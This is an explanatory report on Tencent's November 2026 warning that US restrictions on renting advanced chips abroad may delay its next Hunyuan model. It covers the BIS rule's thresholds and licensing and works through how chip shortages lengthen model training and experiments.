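# Tencent's statement that US chip restrictions will slow the training of its next AI model

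## What Martin Lau said on 18 November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, told financial analysts on the company's quarterly results call that new US restrictions on advanced chips would affect the training of its AI models. He said the next version of its Hunyuan model might take longer to come out. Two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, had released an interim final rule (the November rule) that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

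The call began at 8 p.m. Beijing time, and 东方财富网 streamed it live (*【视频直播】腾讯控股2026年第三季度业绩电话会*, 2026). *小微日活3000万* (2026), from the Chinese technology business newsletter 卫夕指北, gives a detailed account based on the record of the call. In that account, Robin Zhu of the brokerage Bernstein opened with a question about the rule.

Morningstar's *Tencent Holdings Ltd* describes Tencent as the world's largest game publisher and the operator of WeChat, the app people in China use to send messages, pay, shop and watch videos. WeChat had 1.449 billion monthly accounts at the end of September, according to the company's results announcement, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Games, social networks and similar services brought in 47% of Tencent's revenue in the third quarter. Another 31% came from the segment that includes its cloud business, which rents computing power and software to other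 companies. Pony Ma is chairman and chief executive. On its results call for the last quarter of 2025, Tencent introduced Lau as the president, who would review strategy, and James Mitchell as the chief strategy officer, who would review the business.

Hunyuan, or Hy for short, is Tencent's family of large AI models. The company released the current version, Hy4, on 4 November 2026, and a cheaper variant, Hy4 Flash, in the week of the call. The models run in Tencent's products, including WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work that also uses other companies' models.

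### Training, inference and chips

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers. Hy4 has 770 billion of them, according to 中国企业家杂志's *腾讯到了生死存亡”，马化腾亮牌* (2026), an article in the business magazine China Entrepreneur. Training sets these numbers. A computer predicts what comes next in a passage of text, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Later rounds reward the model for following instructions and finishing tasks. Training also includes the many small trials that engineers run before committing to the main run, because these trials need the same kind of chips.

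Inference is the use of a finished model to answer users' requests, during which the model's numbers stay fixed. The model reads and writes in tokens, small pieces of text that are often only part of a word, and companies measure the use of their models in tokens. Tencent reports that WorkBuddy has more than ten million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly ten million each. This is far more than users type, because the count includes the documents and earlier steps that an agent rereads as it works.

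Training and inference both essentially consist of multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers. AI chips are processors that do thousands of these operations at once. Most developers prefer chips designed by the US company Nvidia, and Huawei and others design alternatives in China. To train a large model, a company links thousands of chips to work as one machine, often for weeks. Inference needs fewer chips working together, because a small group can handle a request without waiting for the rest. Lau and Mitchell both relied on this difference in their answers.

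BIS first restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those too, and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence even for the H20, but it reversed course that summer, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 中国企业家杂志 cited recent reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. For most of these years, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent it in a data centre abroad. The November rule restricts such rentals.

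### The answer, in order

Lau began with the loss of computing power. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026), in the magazine Fortune, quotes him in English as calling the restrictions "unfortunate" and saying "It sets everyone back in China". The broadcaster CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) has the same phrase. Lau went on to say that Chinese companies now have less computing power that they can actually use, both rented and built for themselves. The detail about renting and building comes from two news flashes published within two hours of the start of the call: 东方财富网's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026), a dispatch from the newspaper STAR Market Daily, and 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), from the site known in English as TMTPost.

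The mention of companies' own data centres is a little odd if Lau had only the limits on renting in mind. Part of the explanation may be that the November rule also requires exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as Ganglani reports, and a Chinese company might have wanted to build there. Lau may also have been thinking of Nvidia's reported halt to H200 sales. 中国企业家杂志 ties his remark about reduced computing power to that halt and not to the November rule. In *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), the financial news outlet Caixin (财新网) has Lau talking about a US "embargo", a broader term. Zhu's question was about the November rule, but Lau's answer probably covered everything that had recently made chips harder to get, so the rule may not account for the whole delay.

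Lau then turned from computing power to models, saying that training would suffer and that Tencent might need longer in the near term to release the next version of Hunyuan. He was more positive about efficiency. According to 钛媒体, he said Tencent has found that computing efficiency in both training and inference rises quickly each year, and that the method used to train Hy4 was already highly efficient. The version of this remark in 东方财富网 is garbled, with a puzzling reference to training at Hy4 "precision". The remark offers only limited reassurance. A company that trains efficiently needs fewer chips for a given model, but if Hy4's training was already efficient, the easiest savings may be gone, and Lau still expected that the next version could be slow to arrive.

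Lau closed by saying that over the long run more Chinese companies would rely on a domestic supply chain and domestic chips, and that the restrictions would "speed up" that industry's development. Reports differ on how much he said Chinese suppliers would take over. 东方财富网 mentions no limit. 钛媒体 reports that they will gradually join in inference and doesn't mention training. Ganglani also reports that Lau agreed domestic supply should cover inference, particularly for Tencent's smaller and more efficient models, and then predicted that all Chinese companies would have to depend on Chinese chips. None of these accounts reports him saying that Chinese chips will make up for the lost training capacity in time for the next Hunyuan.

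Mitchell gave a different message about the cloud business. "We actually don't see an impact," he said, because that business was "primarily running inference". He added that Tencent could now do this work on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. His claim was fairly narrow, that cloud revenue does not depend on the kind of computing power that the restrictions remove. Whether Chinese chips can handle the work is a separate question. The word "primarily" also leaves room for uses other than inference. Tencent credits part of the quarter's faster cloud growth to putting more computing power into renting out chips, and customers can use rented chips for training.

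Mitchell also disclosed something more concrete than anything in Lau's answer. According to 卫夕指北, he said Tencent had paid in advance for computing power under a number of contracts and was now leaving some of them because of the recent changes. He added that Tencent might get money back in some future quarters. A company does not usually give up computing power it has already paid for, especially while it says that everyone is short of it. By the evening of the call, Tencent was already giving up capacity it had planned to use, though Mitchell did not say how much or whether it was meant for training.

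### "Will" or "may"

Reports differ on how firmly Lau spoke about the next model, but the difference is not simply between English-language and Chinese reports. *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网科技), is as firm as Fortune's report.

| Report | What it has Tencent saying about the next model | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 东方财富网, 18 November | The next generation may need longer before release | Paraphrase, executive not named |
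| 凤凰网科技, 18 November | Training the next generation will need longer | Paraphrase, executive not named |
| 钛媒体, 18 November | In the near term, the next version may need longer before release | Paraphrase, names Lau |
| 卫夕指北, 19 November | In the near term, "we may need longer" to release the next version | Quotation, in Chinese translation |
| Ganglani, 20 November | It would now take longer to train the next version | Paraphrase, names Lau |

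The cautious wording is better supported. It appears in the only report that quotes the sentence directly, and in two others published the same evening, whose details differ enough to suggest that neither was copied from the other. Both versions without the "may" are summaries, which tend to omit such qualifiers. For example, the key points at the top of the article in the newsletter 卫夕指北 have Lau saying that the next version needs longer, but the quotation further down keeps the "may".

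It is unclear how strongly Lau hedged. The executives spoke in English, but none of these reports quotes his English words for this sentence. All three cautious versions use the Chinese word *kěnéng*, which can stand for "may" or "might" and sometimes for "probably". If Lau said "probably", he gave investors a stronger warning of a delay than if he said "might".

The reports also differ over what will take longer. The flat versions say the training will, while the cautious ones say the release will, just after mentioning that training will suffer. Training and release delays usually occur together, but a company can also hold back a finished model, or keep to its release date by training a smaller one. Lau's remark, as quoted, was about when customers would see the next Hunyuan. He said directly that training would be affected, and it is fair to infer from the order of his remarks that a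 shortage of computing power would cause the delay.

Lau did not say when the next version would come out, how long the delay would be, how large the model would be, or how many chips Tencent had lost or still had. There is no official schedule to measure "longer" against. The newsletter 卫夕指北 counts a major Hunyuan release about every two months since the spring. It says the market had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year and concludes that Hy5 will now miss that date. Lau spoke only of the next version, and since Tencent released previews of both Hy3 and Hy4 before the full versions, it is not certain which product he meant.

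### The fall in the share price

中国企业家杂志 reports that Tencent's shares fell 6.71% the next day, to their lowest point of 2026. It attributes the fall to the drop in profit and to worry about the supply of computing power in China after the Nvidia news. The fall can't be treated as the market's estimate of what the restrictions will cost Tencent, because investors in Hong Kong had already had two trading days to react to the November rule. The quarterly results also came out after the close on 18 November and the call followed that evening, so the accounts and Lau's warning both reached the market before it opened the next day.

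Tencent's revenue rose 8% to 207.3 billion yuan, short of the 210.8 billion that analysts had expected according to *Abkühlung im Spielegeschäft bremst Tencent* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA on trend.at. Operating profit fell 7%. Adjusted profit, which leaves out investment gains and which many investors follow, fell 6%. According to 财新网, Tencent had increased its profit by more than 10% in every quarter of the previous year. In *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？* (2026), the research firm Dolphin Research (海豚研究) called the fall in adjusted profit the first year-on-year fall in four years. Capital expenditure was far above forecast, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

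Net profit before those adjustments, however, was 63.6 billion yuan, well above the 59.5 billion that analysts had forecast, and on its own gave investors no reason to sell. But it was lifted by Tencent's net gains from investments and other items, which rose from 2.8 billion yuan to 10.1 billion over the year, while operating profit fell by 4.4 billion. Shareholders worried about the cost of AI would have found their worry confirmed in the accounts without listening to the call. The shares had also been falling for most of the year, and after the latest drop they were about 44% below their level at the start of it. Lau's warning may well have added to the selling on 19 November, but the share price cannot show by how much.

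## The US rule on renting advanced chips abroad

Before November 2026, US export controls on AI chips mostly restricted shipments of the chips themselves. A supplier needed a licence to ship an advanced Nvidia chip to China, but a company in Malaysia or Japan could import the same chip without one, install it in a data centre and rent it to a Chinese customer. The customer could upload its training text, run the training from an office in Shenzhen and download the finished model, all without the chip entering China. This is usually called remote access.

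The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS reasoned that an export took place when someone shipped hardware abroad or let a foreigner download software, and that a customer who only ran a program on another company's server received neither. It reaffirmed this position in 2014 and did not change it when it began restricting AI chips in October 2022.

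Chinese companies then rented more and more computing power abroad, and it now makes up nearly a third of their computing power for AI, according to the Straits Times report *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Thailand and Malaysia as examples of places where such rentals were legal. Washington had already acted in May 2026 against a related route through Chinese companies' overseas units.

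### What now needs a licence

The November rule is 132 pages long and took effect on 19 November 2026, the day after Lau spoke. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of it. The rule's main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

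BIS has attached a condition to the export of the chip rather than declaring that renting it out is an export, which is why Wiley describes the old position as narrowed but not entirely overturned. The condition still applies after the chip is delivered. If an operator in Japan buys Nvidia chips for local customers and later wants to rent a large number of them to Tencent, that change of use needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The condition also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server. It appears not to cover a data centre inside the United States if its chips never left the country.

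The separate provision on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil requires a licence regardless of who will use the chips. A Malaysian operator therefore needs one even if all its customers are Malaysian. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can thus keep building in Malaysia, but section 744.24 would still apply if it wanted to rent a large cluster there to Tencent. Japan is not among the five countries, so only the limit on serving Chinese customers applies there.

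Whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The provision covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country on a US arms embargo list, which includes mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran and North Korea. Tencent is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Shenzhen, so it counts as Chinese, and so would a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore. Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the rule, which covers "direct or indirect access", as quoted in *Nvidia*, a National Review post (Stuttaford, 2026). Data centres also have to check who owns and controls their customers.

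The limit on remote access exempts qualifying commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks run. Tencent may be able to use this exception, because it uses such systems to choose videos and advertisements. It could perhaps run more of them on rented chips abroad and free some of its chips in China for training. It could not quietly move a large rented cluster from recommendations to Hunyuan, because that too would be a change of use.

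The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, which affects the supply of Chinese chips. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. Morrison Foerster, Wiley and Stan all give this figure. TPP is the measure of chip power in US export rules, which define it for a single chip as:

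TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can in theory perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each of these counts as two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. AI chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses less precise arithmetic. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

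Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them are enough. That many would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's largest racks, which hold 72 chips of this generation each.

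Two years ago, developers were training leading models on clusters much larger than the threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model known for its low training cost, on 2,048 H800s, or 2.7 times the threshold. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same TPP. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, or 21 times the threshold, for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models the same year. Tencent has not said how many chips it used for Hy4. DeepSeek's run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 760 H100s at the same efficiency, it would have taken five months instead of about two.

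TPP measures speed, so the rule doesn't limit how long a company can rent chips. A Chinese customer could keep 700 H100s running for years without its supplier needing a licence under section 744.24. Such a rental is useful for small experiments and even more useful for inference. If each of Hy4's 770 billion parameters takes up one byte, a copy of the model fits comfortably in the memory of 16 H100s, and 760 H100s could hold 47 copies.

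### Per customer or per data centre

It is less clear whether the 12 million threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of an operator's Chinese customers together. Stuttaford quotes wording about computing power provided "to or for an entity", and Wiley also uses the singular. Read literally, this sets a threshold for each customer. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies", and applies the threshold to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests that an operator has to add its Chinese customers together. The firm also lists the threshold and the method of adding up as key issues for public comments, so operators may well ask BIS to clarify this.

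The difference matters in some cases and not in others:

| Rental | If BIS counts each customer separately | If BIS adds Chinese customers together |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in one data centre (15.8 million TPP) | Licence | Licence |
| Three Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each in one data centre (7.9 million TPP each, 23.7 million together) | No licence | Licence |
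| One Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of two linked data centres (15.8 million TPP) | Licence | Licence |
| One Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of two unconnected data centres (7.9 million TPP each) | No licence | No licence |

The table leaves out the separate licence for chips going to the five countries. A company that wants thousands of chips for training would exceed the threshold under either reading, so the ambiguity matters more to small customers than to Tencent.

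Neither reading limits what one Chinese company can rent worldwide. In principle, Tencent could rent 500 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres. These would be little use for training one large model. The chips would have to exchange results constantly, and data centres that are networked to share resources and work as a unit count as linked. Scattered sites are more practical for inference, but BIS might still treat them as linked if a cloud service moves requests between them to balance the load.

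### Existing contracts and new licences

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS can't recall chips already running in Malaysia, but it can make it hard for the operator to buy more, which is a serious threat to a company that depends on Nvidia for every expansion.

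The 90 days apply to services already running, while goods on their way to a customer get only a conditional grace period of 30 days. This may help explain Mitchell's remark, made the evening before the rule took effect, that Tencent was leaving some contracts for computing power it had paid for in advance. Tencent could probably have kept contracts for chips it was already using until February, but contracts for chips not yet delivered were at risk immediately. So Tencent was probably giving up mostly future capacity, though Mitchell did not say so, or say that the data centres were abroad.

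Suppliers and lenders also reacted well before February. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Bankers also put on hold a proposed US$480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Tencent may have faced suppliers who no longer wanted to deliver, regardless of what the rule would eventually have allowed.

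Tencent's longer-term losses depend partly on how many licences the US government grants. Licences for large training clusters are unlikely, given the rule's stated aim. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that, according to the rule's text, the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. However, Kok and colleagues report that the same administration had granted some licences to ship Nvidia's H200 to China itself. Approval is therefore possible, but a bank is unlikely to lend hundreds of millions of dollars based on that possibility.

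BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the way operators add up their customers. The rule stays in force in the meantime.

### The case for the rule and the objections

In its press release, BIS (2026) argues that advances in cloud computing have made it increasingly possible for countries that cannot import the chips to use American computing power. The rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on shipment. This makes a good deal of sense, because if the US government is worried about what a Chinese model could do, it matters little whether the company trained it in Malaysia or in Shenzhen. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, went further in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying, "Our most advanced AI chips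 are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." That is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences, which are closer to a policy of permitting China to have some advanced chips.

Much of the criticism is about how the administration produced the rule. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Stuttaford cites press reports of considerable disagreement within the administration, in which the Commerce Department supposedly favoured a more lenient approach. Yet The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the department itself was finishing the rule shortly before its release. The Treasury and the council may have taken over an existing draft,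 or the unusual attribution may mainly reflect who won the disagreement.

The administration also issued the rule without first asking for comments. It relied on a 2018 export control law and used a procedure that, as Johnson notes, agencies often reserve for emergencies. Officials had some time to consult, since they had been working on a remote access rule since at least August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. One reasonable defense is that a long consultation would have given Chinese companies, which were already scrambling for overseas capacity, time to rent as much as they could. The August report also shows that the idea predates the upheaval at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the release after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US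 officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. He was reinstated on 23 November.

Some objections concern the rule's content. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers "significant but contestable", and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to worry about them. The choice of the five countries is also open to question. The rule describes them as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with users the US wants to exclude. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a little-known site about the US government, objects that the rule gives no evidence for each country. Singapore's government has been careful in public, and has reason to be, since the rule lists import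 restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Its ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

On 17 November, the day after the release, China's commerce ministry said it strongly opposed the rule and asked for talks. "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures," it said in a statement that Stanciuc quotes. The ministry argued that the restrictions went against agreements between Trump and Xi Jinping and put the global supply of chips at risk. Its opposition is somewhat inconsistent with Beijing's own policy of urging companies to use Chinese chips and holding back approval for a large shipment of H200s. Renting abroad had let those companies use Nvidia's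 chips without China importing them.

The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be. Stuttaford suggests they could involve rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics and whose supply China largely controls. The rule took effect two days after the warning, shortly before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen. A truce that lowered tariffs between the two countries is due to end in January 2027, the same month the comment period closes. China will therefore have a chance to bargain over the rule before the February deadline for existing data centres.

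## Why less computing power means a later model

A company that loses chips can still train the model it had planned, but the work takes longer. It is fairly easy to estimate how long the main training run will take, but harder to estimate the time needed for the experiments before it and the training rounds after it. A shortage can delay a model more in those stages than in the main run.

### The arithmetic of the main run

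The number of operations in a training run is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and training tokens are the tokens it reads during the run. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier text, which matters mainly for very long documents.

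Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Hy4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. According to the model card for the preview version, *Hy4 Preview*, 77 of the model's 78 layers have 257 experts each. One expert processes every token, and the model picks eight of the other 256 for each token. The dimensions on the card imply that the experts hold about 747 billion of the model's 770 billion parameters, but that each token uses only 26 billion of these. Each token also uses the 23 billion parameters outside the experts, which brings the total to the 49 billion active parameters that Tencent reports. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) gives the same total and active parameter counts for the final version.

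The length of the run then depends on the chips:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Peak speed is what a chip could do per second if it never had to wait. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, it is about 990 trillion operations. In a real run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in a main run of 2.66 million chip-hours, which works out at about 35% of peak. *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (张贝贝, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a higher share of 40% to 50% for H100s in the later stages of training very large models.

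Tencent has not published the number of training tokens for Hy4. Its model card mentions only that the preview used more data than earlier models. The system card that came out with the final version is mainly about safety tests, as 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) describes it. The example below therefore combines Hy4's real number of active parameters with an assumed 30 trillion tokens. That is about twice what DeepSeek used for V3 and a little less than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The total is:

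6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations

At 35% of peak, the run would take this long:

| Illustrative run | 10,000 H100s | 7,000 H100s | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 29 days | 42 days | 13 days |
| A model needing four times the computation | 118 days | 168 days | 50 days |

A fourfold increase in training computation from one generation to the next would not be unusual. The preview of Hy3 had 21 billion active parameters, according to Tencent, so Hy4 has 2.3 times as many. If Tencent also trained Hy4 on about 70% more tokens, the training took about four times as much computation as Hy3's.

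Losing 30% of the chips, for example, would make any training run 43% longer. For a model like Hy4, this would add less than two weeks, which a company could partly make up by shortening its tests before release. For the larger model, it would add seven weeks, almost as long as the usual gap between major Hunyuan releases. With a loss of this size, the main run alone could therefore explain a noticeable delay if Tencent had planned a much bigger model, but not a delay of half a year.

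### Experiments, failed runs and later training

The main run is only one use of a laboratory's chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that less than half of this went to the final training runs of its released models. Most of the rest probably went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released. The balance can be different at a small laboratory. Jacob Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, reported in 2025 that developing a series of its models had about half the environmental impact of the final training, or about a third of the total. No Chinese company has published a comparable breakdown, so it is uncertain where Tencent falls between the two.

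Engineers plan the main training run by testing different designs and data mixtures on small models. They then repeat the most promising trials at larger sizes, because some improvements disappear as a model grows. In interviews that 凤凰网科技 published on 24 November 2026, Chinese researchers talked about these experiments when asked whether they had enough chips. One at a large company could use more than a thousand chips at peak times but thought even ten times as many might not be enough for large experiments. Another, at an independent laboratory, sometimes spent half a day trying to get one or two servers for a single trial.

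These researchers were anonymous, and people in their position would nearly always like more chips. Two others at large companies said their teams had enough for now, although one had noticed that fewer of Nvidia's recent chips were available lately. The article also reports that the largest companies had enough high-end chips in reserve for the current round of models. This is consistent with a company like Tencent still being able to carry out a main run but having to ration the work around it.

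Rationing can cause a much longer delay than the table shows. Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 H100s and uses half for the main run and half for experiments. It then loses 6,000 chips, or 30%, but keeps 10,000 on the main run. That leaves 4,000 for experiments, a cut of 60%. A set of trials that would have taken eight weeks now takes 20, so the main run starts 12 weeks late. If the laboratory had split the loss evenly, the trials would have taken a little over 11 weeks and the main run for a model like Hy4 would have taken 13 days longer, for a total delay of about five weeks.

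Real laboratories have more flexibility than this. They can drop the least promising trials and start some of the work for the next model while the current one is still training. But with fewer trials, they are more likely to choose a poor design and find out only during the main run. The researcher at the independent laboratory said his company could put all its computing power into one model, but if that attempt failed, its research would fall behind because it had little capacity to run an alternative in parallel.

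The time lost to a failure depends on its cause. Faults in individual chips are common in large clusters, so engineers regularly save copies of the model and usually lose only hours when they go back to a recent one. A flaw in the training data or the design can set them back much further. If they discover one halfway through the 118-day run in the example and have to start again, they lose about eight weeks. With 7,000 chips, they would lose 12 weeks, and they would be less likely to have a second model in progress to fall back on.

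Training after the main run also takes more computing power than it used to. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. A single attempt at a long programming task can take hours and use many tokens. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that this later training for V3.2 had used more than 10% as much computing power as the main run, compared with less than 1% for V3. In July 2025 the US company xAI said the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model was on the scale of a main run. Laboratories also use existing models to write practice problems and solutions, which takes more chips.

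Tencent reports in the Hy4 preview's model card that the preview's later training was "substantially larger" than before, but gives no figure. It also saw room for improvement in both the main run and the later training. The preview and the final version of Hy4 are the same size, so Tencent may well have made most of the improvements between them through later training, without a new main run. If the next version of Hunyuan is also an update without a new main run, the table is of little use for estimating its delay, which would depend mainly on how many chips are available for reinforcement learning.

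Tencent was short of computing power well before the November rule. In August, 第一财经's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026) reported that Tang Daosheng (汤道生), who runs Tencent's cloud business, had written in an internal magazine that a severe shortage across the company had slowed model training and product development. On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, 财新网 reported that several Chinese companies were releasing new models more slowly. That slowdown must have begun before the rule could affect training, so Lau's warning seems to describe an existing problem getting worse.

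### What a laboratory can give up

A laboratory with too few chips can keep its plan and release the model later. This makes most sense if more chips will arrive soon, but Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects the shortage in China to last another two years, according to *调查｜国产算力 涉过那条河* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (21st Century Business Herald). A person close to Tencent told the newspaper that the company had decided to cut some loss-making businesses to free resources to buy chips next year. But money may not be enough. 凤凰网科技 reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs more than 20 million yuan in China, five times the price at the start of the year, and that buyers cannot find a steady supply even at that price.

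The laboratory can instead shrink the main run to fit the chips it has. In the example, it could finish in the original 29 days on 7,000 H100s by cutting the training text from 30 trillion tokens to 21 trillion, or the active parameters from 49 billion to about 34 billion. It could also cut both by about 16%, to 25 trillion tokens and 41 billion parameters. The loss in quality would probably be modest. A widely used formula DeepMind researchers published in 2022 implies that 30% less computation raises the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by about 6%. But they fitted it to older model designs, and a small difference in prediction error can matter more in long tasks, where mistakes accumulate.

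A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which is attractive for a company with as many users as Tencent. But Tencent's managers said on the August results call that Hunyuan 5 would keep moving towards the best performance in the industry, according to 华尔街见闻's *腾讯电话会* (2026). Releasing a smaller model on time would make that harder, so Tencent has a reason to accept a delay.

Cutting experiments protects the current model's release date but sets back the next model, because many of the next model's methods come from experiments that engineers run while finishing the current one. A company can do this for one model without much visible harm, but it becomes a poor strategy if the shortage lasts two years.

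Tencent could also take chips from inference or from its cloud customers. In August Lau ranked the company's priorities as its own models, then its applications, then renting out computing power. But in the third quarter, its revenue from renting out chips rose by more than 30% from the previous quarter, according to 卫夕指北. A quarter earlier, managers had said Tencent would not resell computing power it had paid for in advance, though it could have made a profit of over 30%. Some of the rented-out chips might help with the next Hunyuan if Tencent took them back.

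It is not clear how many of the chips Tencent rents out would be suitable for training. Customers have contracts, and Tencent uses the rental income to show investors a return on its spending. Some of the chips may also be too weak, or too scattered, for a large training run. Using chips more efficiently is a more promising possibility. Mitchell said Tencent had recently made great progress in the number of tokens it could produce with a fixed number of chips. If it can serve the same users with fewer chips, it can move some of the suitable ones to training without cutting anyone off, although growing demand could easily take up the freed chips.

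Other Chinese laboratories have already had to limit access to their models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July 2026, soon after it launched Kimi K3, according to *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”* (吕, 2026), an article from the financial news outlet Yicai. It did so to keep the service working for existing subscribers, not to free up chips for training. 财新网 reports that DeepSeek's users began to run into limits on its chat service on 15 November. A successful model increases demand for inference at the same time as engineers want chips to train its successor.

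### How much efficiency can make up for

Lau's remark that computing efficiency rises quickly every year could mean two things. One is that each chip achieves a larger share of its peak speed. In the example, raising that share from 35% to 50% would make up for the loss of 3,000 chips, because 7,000 chips at 50% do as much work as 10,000 at 35%. But these gains run out, and Lau's description of Hy4's training suggests that Tencent may already have made most of them.

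The other meaning is reaching the same quality with fewer operations, through better designs, data and training methods. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, and it has continued for much longer. In a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a given amount of computation can achieve what would have taken about 2.8 times as much a year earlier. Moonshot's recent progress has been similar. 吕 reports that Kimi K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as effectively as K2, released a year earlier.

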